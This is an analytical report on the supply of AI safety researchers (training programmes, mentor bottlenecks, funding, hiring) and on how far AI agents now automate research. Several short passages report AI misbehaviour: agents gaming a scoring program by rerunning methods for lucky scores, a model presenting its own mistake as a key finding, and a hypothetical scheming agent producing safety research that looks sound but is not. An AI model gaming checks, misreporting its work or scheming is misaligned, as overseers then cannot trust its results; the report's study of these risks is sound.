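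ARENA has turned away far more people as applications have grown. It received about 280 applications for its autumn 2025 course, about 370 for the next one and 571 for summer 2026, but each class had only 27 to 29 people. Participants learn to build a small language model, train models by trial and error and design safety tests. They estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks, about a month longer than the five-week course.

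End-of-course surveys reveal little about placement, as the summer class shows. Six of the 26 people who finished had safety jobs, but all six had accepted them before the course began. Six more were in a hiring process, two of them because of contacts they made during the course. Another 13 were applying or planned to apply, and one was going into a neighbouring field.

MATS has also become harder to enter. Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The programme pays and houses its fellows and gives each one a mentor and a research manager. Fellows can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* reports that roughly 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts were accepted.

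MATS used to report that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. Its newer figure, which covers everyone who took part before 2026, is 75%. The drop could mean that recent fellows are still looking for work, that older ones have left the field, or that MATS changed its categories slightly. Either figure would make MATS alumni a large part of the field. MATS counted 446 fellows before the summer 2026 programme, and 75% of them is about 335 people, more than half of the 604 technical staff listed in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. That list missed many people, so the true proportion must be lower.

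Anthropic's fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. More than 65% of fellows have since published work from it. A fellow receives $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months that comes to roughly $127,000 per person, not counting the mentor's time.

### Months of training after years of study

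Someone who took an introductory course, ARENA, SPAR and MATS in turn would spend about eight months in training and roughly eight more waiting for places. MATS, for example, closed applications on 6 September 2026 for a programme that starts on 19 January 2027. The whole route takes about 16 months, or around two years with a MATS extension. A strong applicant who went straight to MATS would need seven months.

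Like the other quick routes into AI research, though, these programmes mostly retrain people who already have a university education. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA in summer 2026, 12 held a doctorate or were working on one, compared with 7 of 29 in the previous class. Eight of the 26 had already done safety work or a safety fellowship, and only two were full-time undergraduate or master's students. Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate for its fellowship, and its successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity, among other fields.

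The route from university to safety research takes seven years or more for someone who completes a doctorate first. A fall in doctoral entry would eventually affect the training programmes, but they recruit from so many subjects that a smaller computing class would make little noticeable difference.

Not all of the roughly 2,000 research fellows expected in 2026 are new to the field, and a person who did both SPAR and MATS that year would count twice.

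### Why short courses don't remove the limit

Fellows learn research by doing it with someone who can tell them which questions are worth asking and when to abandon an idea. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows, whereas a BlueDot facilitator leads a group of eight. An introductory course can therefore double in size within months, but a fellowship needs more mentors, who take much longer to train.

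Suppose that each mentor produces one recruit a year who stays in the field, and that a quarter of recruits become mentors themselves. If M(t) is the number of mentors in year t and d is the number of years a recruit needs to become a mentor, then:

*M(t+1) = M(t) + 0.25 · M(t+1−d)*

If a pool grows by the same factor g every year, g must satisfy *g^(d−1) · (g−1) = 0.25*. The table shows the solutions. The last column assumes that the pool was already growing at the stated rate.

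| Years to become a mentor | Growth of the pool per year | Time to double | 100 mentors after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3.1 years | 931 |
| 2 | about 21% | 3.7 years | 657 |
| 5 | about 14.5% | 5.1 years | 388 |

In all three rows, the same share of recruits become mentors, but a longer lag lowers the growth rate as well as delaying the result. With a one-year lag, this year's new mentors equal a quarter of the present pool, whereas with a five-year lag they equal a quarter of the much smaller pool of four years earlier.

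A field that can't shorten the lag can instead increase the number of future mentors each mentor trains. If half of recruits became mentors instead of a quarter, or if each mentor produced two lasting recruits, the pool would grow about 22% a year even with a five-year lag. That is slightly faster than if the lag were cut to two years.

The right lag between entering the field and mentoring depends on what the mentor has to do. SPAR looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late doctoral student or a MATS fellow, and asks for only 2 to 10 hours a week. Some of its mentors may have entered the field only a year or two earlier, which helps explain how SPAR could grow by about 50% from one round to the next. People who can set the direction of a whole research team probably need much longer, but nobody has published data on how long.

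### Mentors, jobs or money

The evidence from MATS suggests that any shortage is of people it considers good enough to lead research, rather than of volunteers. Applications from would-be mentors grow by about 50% a year, according to Kidd, while the number of researchers MATS places in the field grows by only 25%. MATS accepted 27% of mentor applicants for its winter 2026 programme, down from all of them in summer 2022. It could take more if it lowered its standards, though it may also lack the research managers, space or money to support them.

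The number of jobs is a plausible alternative limit, since safety employers attract large numbers of applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next* (2026) draws on 25 new interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with employers and recruiters. One organisation had 670 applications for a single post. Reading them at five minutes each would take 56 hours, and candidates reported that some reviewers spend 30 seconds on an application. One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a role managing a small team.

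Yet posts stay open for months. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified, but others said that people with impressive CVs did poorly on real tasks. The interviews can't show how common each problem is, because most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject. But they suggest that employers would often rather leave a post empty than risk a poor hire. This is reasonable for an organisation with few managers, because a recruit who needs close supervision takes up their limited time.

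80,000 Hours describes a field with many early-career people and few experienced managers, where experienced researchers sometimes have to manage even though their strengths lie elsewhere. It also cites an estimate of only about 300 fellows in non-research programmes in 2026, compared with 2,000 in research programmes. IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised a job helping to run the fellowship.

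Funding comes from very few sources. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, helps fund BlueDot, ARENA and MATS, so a change in its priorities could shrink three steps of the route at once. The group that classified safety papers at the main conferences also counted the funders that authors thanked in those papers. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers and the next largest philanthropic funder in ten.

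It is less clear whether money limits growth now. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) reports that her team at Coefficient Giving, which now has 11 staff, gave away more than $150 million in 2025, or nearly $14 million per person. She also asks for more people to start projects, which suggests that good proposals are scarcer than grants, though applicants the team rejected might disagree. The sum is also small compared with the labs' budgets. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent as much on computing and staff in just over two days.

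### The case for more founders

Kidd argues that the field needs more people who start and run organisations, but gives them too little status and pay. Researchers get the prestige, invitations and podcast interviews, so people who could build organisations become researchers instead. People drawn to AI safety by worry about catastrophe also tend to be cautious, which doesn't suit a founder. Kidd adds that donors have sometimes held back the growth of young organisations for fear of diluting the field's quality, while frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year.

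Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. At MATS's rate of 25% a year, the field would grow only sixfold.

A mentor who leaves research to start an organisation can still ease the shortage of mentors. Suppose the organisation handles recruitment, housing and management for five other mentors, so that each can train two people a year instead of one. The field gains five recruits a year and loses the one the founder would have trained.

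Kidd runs a training programme and acknowledges the conflict of interest. In the longest critical reply, one critic rejected the premise that a lack of founders stops the field from growing, arguing that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other large organisations could absorb many more people. The critic wanted more new organisations, but only from founders who understand the problem well, and predicted that other founders would end up selling training material to the labs and might make things worse. Kidd answered that he knew of two such companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety.

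They also disagreed about dilution. Kidd thinks selective programmes can keep standards high however many people apply. The critic replied that large numbers of applicants learn to imitate whatever the selectors look for, and claimed that half of recent MATS fellows could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disputed this, citing rising coding scores, mentor ratings and job placements. Both could be partly right, since fellows' machine learning skill could improve while their interest in the long-term risks declines. Such fellows would find it easier to move into capabilities research.

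Falling acceptance rates show only that applications have grown faster than places, so they don't settle the argument. Another commenter warned that multiplier effects are easy to overestimate, because newcomers may drift towards easier problems that don't matter.

Bergal offers some evidence that programmes change careers. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team funded among the four main influences on their careers. Student groups were named most often, by 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours, by 20%. But the survey left out people who attended the same events and then did something else, so it can't measure a success rate.

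### The case against encouraging everyone to switch

In *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (2025), Dan MacKinlay argues that advisers can't know whether they are encouraging too many people to move into the field. His example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who donates a tenth of her income and considers taking six months off to look for a safety job. If she succeeds, she may displace someone almost as good, and if she fails, charities lose the donations she would have made.

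The value of another applicant depends on how much talent varies. Suppose 100 jobs are available and the average applicant would do work worth $100,000 a year. If talent follows an exponential distribution, in which outstanding people are only moderately rare and moderately better, a successful extra applicant does work worth, on average, $100,000 a year more than the person they displace would have done. With 1,000 applicants, one more has about a 10% chance of success and so adds about $10,000 a year on average. With 10,000 applicants, the chance falls to about 1% and the added value to about $1,000.

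If a few people are many times better than everyone else, a much wider search is worthwhile, because one more application might come from such a person. MacKinlay finds that too many people may apply even then. In one of his scenarios, the field would do best with about 11,600 applicants, but more than 178,000 would find it worthwhile to apply. Another attempt costs an applicant only about $690, but the field does better only if that applicant adds at least $18,000 of benefit.

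Those totals are far larger than any real applicant pool, and they come from parameters MacKinlay chose for illustration. His main complaint is that nobody collects the data needed to choose better ones: how many people try to switch, how many succeed and how much their abilities differ. The programmes' reports have the same gap. ARENA turned down more than 530 people in one round, and its report doesn't follow their later careers.

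The post drew few replies. One reader, who gives only to animal welfare charities, noted that such donors are choosing between two causes, not only between donating and working. MacKinlay agreed that converting everything into dollars of donations hides the comparison between causes. He also thinks the problem is milder for young people, who give up less by trying.

80,000 Hours reports that the best candidate for a safety job is often much better than the next best, and that strong people tend to receive several offers. If so, talent is unevenly distributed and wide recruitment makes sense. But 80,000 Hours exists to recruit people, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and rejected candidates face drawbacks that the recruiter doesn't.

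MacKinlay advises people to apply for a few jobs before resigning and to treat a refused career grant as a warning. BlueDot Impact offers career grants of $20,000 to $200,000, which move some of the risk from the applicant to a donor.

A long route also appeals less to people who expect rapid progress in AI. In a discussion of Bergal's essay on LessWrong, an online forum, one commenter with a forecast date of 2028 said they would already put less effort into the early stages of recruitment. Another replied that newcomers don't need five years of experience to be useful, especially when AI models can fill gaps in their knowledge.

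### Competition for the same people

Safety training can also supply capabilities teams, because someone who has learned to train and test language models can do so for either purpose. ARENA therefore selects people partly on how likely they are to choose safety over general AI development. If there are ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, a programme shifts that ratio towards safety unless more than ten out of every 11 graduates go into capabilities. Even if all the MATS alumni who don't work in safety had joined capabilities teams, the programme would have added three safety researchers for each capabilities researcher.

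The labs can outbid everyone else for the best graduates. Anthropic's fellowship pays at a rate of about $200,000 a year. The MATS stipend for winter 2027 is $19,200, or about $1,600 a week if the programme lasts 12 weeks, plus free housing. The gap can grow much larger when fellows become employees, because AI companies can pay people millions of dollars and safety organisations can't, according to 80,000 Hours. Much of this competition moves people between safety jobs, since the 35% of Anthropic fellows who stay on work on safety there. But it still leaves universities and small organisations with fewer people who could train the next group.

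No programme publishes the share of safety researchers who leave the field each year. In the mentor example with a two-year lag, losing 5% of mentors a year would cut the pool's growth from about 21% to 16.5% a year.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why some people might leave a lab. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

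Three people make up between 1.5% and 20% of OpenAI's safety staff, depending on whether Olson's count or McAleese's is closer. If they continue the same work elsewhere, the field loses nobody. The larger risk is that other researchers become less willing to join or to speak openly. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement, but nobody has measured this effect.

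Outside evaluators have begun to place people inside the labs. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organisations had 94 technical FTEs in 2025, 31 of them at METR, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Six people would have been almost a fifth of METR's technical staff that year, though METR has probably grown since.

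The work needs people experienced enough to judge a lab's evidence, and METR, Apollo and Goodfire, among others, also supply mentors to MATS. In the mentor example, if six mentors spent a year inside a lab and stopped supervising, the field would gain six fewer recruits and one or two fewer future mentors.

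## When AI systems do the research: which people remain scarce

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now write most of the code and run many of the experiments at some leading labs. So far they do well when given a clear goal but are much worse at choosing the goal. If they could do everything a researcher does, the number of doctorates, visas and fellowships would stop mattering to a forecast.

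### How much research agents do

Nobody has directly measured the automation fraction on which the forecasting models rely, but the labs publish related figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its staff merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that in a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated roughly four times as much output. Anthropic's best-known figure, an eightfold rise in code per engineer, is a weaker guide because the company concedes that it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, as HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes.

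OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up a system.

OpenAI's agents run for 3.1 workdays for every day a person works, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The Rundown AI notes that running time may have little to do with how much useful research the agents produce. In mid-August, the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* estimates that this spending doubles about every month, and Udinmwen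 (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers now use up to $23,000 a day.

The most useful figures come from a second OpenAI report, published in November, which estimates how often agents finish a research task without human help. The table gives the results as *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports them.

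| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the odds of success keep rising at the same rate, agents will finish 90% of tasks in both groups by early 2028, close to OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. That projection uses data from two dates, and tasks of up to eight hours are much shorter than a research project.

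Success also varies by type of work. Agents succeed at 79% of the tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves finished models to users.

Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, which could bias the figures either way. If they keep for themselves the tasks that agents would probably fail, 46% is too high for research as a whole. If they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the true improvement since March is larger than the table shows.

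Taken at face value, the improvement has a much larger effect than any shortage of graduates. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that still needed a person fell from 77% to 54%, so a lab with the same staff could put 43% more people on each remaining task. In the earlier worked example, the shortage of doctorates left a lab with 2.4% fewer people after a year. Agents improving at this pace would make up for that in about two weeks.

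This calculation assumes that anyone on the staff can do the remaining tasks. If those tasks are mostly choosing experiments and judging results, only experienced people may be able to do them. If a researcher must also spend half an hour checking each eight-hour day of an agent's work, then at 3.1 agent days per human day, checking takes about an hour and a half. If agents ran four times as long, checking would take more than six hours and leave the researcher little time for other work.

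### Epoch AI's work test

Epoch AI tests whether AI systems can do its staff's work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand against the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% means Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. The best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

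*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that AI models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. In a pilot experiment it ran, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A beginner might make the same mistake, but a supervisor would probably catch it.

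The November round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they would replace human reviewers poorly.

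The result of zero tasks slightly understates what AI can do. Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once a model can do it will always show little automation.

AI can also save a lot of time on a task that fails the test. If an article takes ten hours to write and correcting an agent's draft takes four, each writer can produce two and a half times as many articles, even though AI has automated none of them. Anthropic's finding of large gains and Epoch AI's finding of zero automation can therefore both be right.

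Forecasters who need a single number for the automation fraction have a wide range of estimates to choose from. The next table treats each piece of evidence as one estimate. For the two Anthropic figures, it uses METR's formula, in which a lab that automates 75% of tasks gets four times as much done.

| Evidence | Automation fraction |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: eight times as much code per engineer | 88% |
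| Anthropic: four times as much output, by staff estimate | 75% |
| OpenAI: tasks of 2 to 4 hours finished without help | 46% |
| OpenAI: tasks of 4 to 8 hours finished without help | 35% |
| Epoch AI: tasks done to the employee standard | 0% |

The midpoint of METR's range for the start of 2026 was 37.5%, which is compatible with OpenAI's figures but far from the highest and lowest figures in the table.

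Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more direct measure. It lists over sixty tasks that frontier labs do and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 (no use) to 5 (little or no human involvement). The fraction of tasks counted as automated still depends on the score a forecaster requires. In a hypothetical case where 30 of 60 tasks scored 4 and another five scored 5, the fraction would be 58% if a 4 (AI leads the work) were enough, but 8% if a 5 were required. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective.

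General work is also becoming easier to automate. The Remote Labor Index tests AI models on paid freelance projects such as architecture and video editing. The best model's success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

### Safety problems with a score

The strongest evidence that AI can do safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They chose ten ways that models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), inventing facts and complying with prompts designed to get around safety training. For each one, AI agents tried to train a small open model (two to seven billion parameters) to stop doing it.

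Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents shared their results so each could build on the others' findings.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, raising a model's result from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap, 0.3 of a possible 0.6. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any benchmark. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

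On all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods, covering seven of the ten failures. The best agent method overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours, or at most $1,200 each. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the GPUs.

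The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, and the researchers couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored high by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The methods may also have side effects. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and the check on general abilities would miss most drops of that size.

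Chen and colleagues found that agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. People with a few years' experience therefore seem to add little once solutions to a problem can be scored reliably.

The agents relied on people to choose the benchmarks and check the scores. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand before accepting each benchmark. They also had to watch for cheating, which they found in 39 of the 1,601 methods. Most cases involved rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

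They also tested whether a model can improve a stronger one, which a lab would need if its newest model were too capable or too untrustworthy to train itself. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full safety training.

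### Judging research without a score

Most research has no benchmark that immediately shows whether an idea is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers rated the proposals in each group from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept only the ratings that researchers felt strongly confident about and the pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

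The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree in 77%. For this estimate, they drew each proposal's score at random from the ratings of researchers in the opposing discussion pair, so different people may have judged the two proposals. Agreement was 83% in the 50 of 92 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals.

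With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from guessing. Its errors seem concentrated in pairs where both proposals answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall score come from the same test, it was right on only about four of the other 18. Guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models focus too much on how well a proposal answers the question, which may not be what makes one answer better than another.

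This kind of judgement doesn't seem to come with general ability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, yet Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance when tested on this judgement.

In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The test also measures agreement, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Research judgement may be scarce, but experts can't yet identify it reliably, even in each other.

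### Why a measurable goal matters

If methods can be scored reliably, an agent can try many of them instead of judging which are good. Suppose that one method in 50 works. An agent that tries 150 methods has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and the scores will show which it is. Without a score, someone has to choose among the 150. A judge who accepts 60% of the good methods and 40% of the bad ones would accept about two good methods and 59 bad ones. Only 3% of the accepted methods would work, compared with 2% of methods picked at random.

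This may favour capabilities research, because much of that work can be scored. A developer can measure how fast a program runs, how well a model predicts text and how many test questions it answers correctly. The most serious safety problems are harder to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that dangerous failures may not yet have a benchmark, because earlier models showed them rarely or not at all. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each test would take days too. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

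In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Pachocki also said that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

The opposite argument is that safety research gains more from AI labour because it has a greater shortage of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. Their agents outperformed people at training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, another problem where results can be scored. Many safety experiments also need little compute. Chen and colleagues needed one GPU for half an hour per method, while a full-scale test of a new training technique can occupy a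 large part of a data centre.

A rough calculation shows how the two arguments compare. If AI makes every capabilities researcher four times as productive, Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.33 implies that research effort rises 1.6-fold, because compute limits the gain. If safety research depends less on compute, and researchers have a weight of 0.67, the same productivity gain would raise safety research effort 2.5-fold. But if half of safety researchers' time goes on work that AI can't speed up, they can at most double their output, and safety research effort would rise at most 1.6-fold, the same as for capabilities. With these numbers, safety gains more than capabilities only if AI can speed up more than about half of safety researchers' work.

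That share is unknown and may change. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that agents could do a huge amount of work testing and improving ways to evaluate AI systems, even if people still have to think through the hardest questions. If this produced reliable tests for problems that lack them, more safety work could be scored. The essay also considers scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. A scheming agent might produce safety research that looks sound but isn't, so how much of its work a lab could use would again depend on human checkers.

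The work that people must still do differs between capabilities and safety research. Capabilities research needs people who can decide which ideas deserve an expensive training run, and they eventually learn from the run whether they were right. Safety research needs people who can imagine a failure before it happens and design a test for it, but their mistakes may go unnoticed until the model is deployed.

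### How beginners become experts

AI agents do best on tasks that have a clear goal and require a few hours or days of work, which are the tasks supervisors usually give to beginners. Employers may therefore hire fewer beginners just as they need more people with judgement.

The best evidence is still the shrinking share of junior roles in Anthropic's technical hiring. AI probably isn't the only cause, because Anthropic became a much more attractive employer over the same period and could fill more roles with experienced people. The company also seems to have stopped adding junior roles as it grows, rather than cutting existing ones.

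A fall in junior hiring takes years to affect the number of senior researchers. Suppose a field has 1,000 senior researchers and loses 5% of them a year. Each year 100 beginners join, and they become senior after five years. If employers halve the number of beginners today, the number of seniors still grows to about 1,230 in five years. It then starts to fall, and after ten years it is about 1,180, which is 16% below the 1,400 it would have reached without the cut. An employer that looked only at its senior staff would see no problem for the first five years, and any extra beginners it hired then would take another five years to become senior.

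Individual labs have little reason to prevent a shortage of senior researchers. A rival can hire a researcher as soon as a lab has finished training them, and a lab that expects near-complete automation by 2032 won't want to fund training that only becomes useful in 2031. The shortage won't matter much if that forecast is right, but if automation stalls on the parts of research that need judgement, the field will lack the senior researchers it most needs.

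Agents might also help beginners learn faster, because a new researcher who can run ten experiments a week instead of one sees ten times as many ideas succeed or fail. Chen and Baig both did their studies during Anthropic's fellowship, which is open to newcomers, so people early in their safety careers designed the tests while agents did much of the routine work. But the fellowship had few places and gave each fellow a mentor, and experienced mentors are already scarce. Nobody has compared the judgement of researchers who learned by doing routine work with that of researchers who learned by supervising agents.

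### Papers no longer count people

AI tools also make it harder to count researchers, because many estimates start from paper counts. The preprint server arXiv, where most AI researchers post their work, limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October 2026. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the cap a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

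The number of scientists can't have doubled in two years. If it grew by 10% while the number of papers doubled, papers per scientist rose by about 80%. Some of these papers may report good research that AI made faster, but an analyst who assumes a fixed number of papers per person would still greatly overestimate the number of new researchers.

The earlier estimate of about 800 people behind safety papers from outside the main safety organisations assumes a person-year of work for each accepted paper. If AI tools have halved the work per paper, the papers represent about 400 people, and the estimate for the technical field falls from about 1,560 to 1,160. AI tools have probably inflated the number of conference papers less than the number on arXiv, because conferences review papers more strictly.

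Safety's share of papers is a more reliable measure than the number of safety papers, since AI tools raise output both inside and outside safety. But the share would still rise too fast if safety papers were easier to automate than others. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study wrote 1,601 short papers, more than twice the 744 safety papers that the three main machine learning conferences accepted in 2025. Nobody submitted the short papers, but the study shows how easy such papers have become to produce.

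Analysts can't simply correct for AI use, because they don't know how much each author relied on it. Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a large language model, but that figure leaves out authors who used one without mentioning it.

Inflated paper counts also lower estimates of what researchers contribute. When Ho and Whitfill used papers to measure research effort, they divided the growth of algorithmic progress by the growth of effort to get the ratio λ/β. If papers grow by 0.35 a year in natural logarithms, as arXiv's recent submissions have, but true research effort grows by 0.20, the ratio comes out 43% too low. A forecast using that ratio would underestimate how much each additional researcher speeds up progress.
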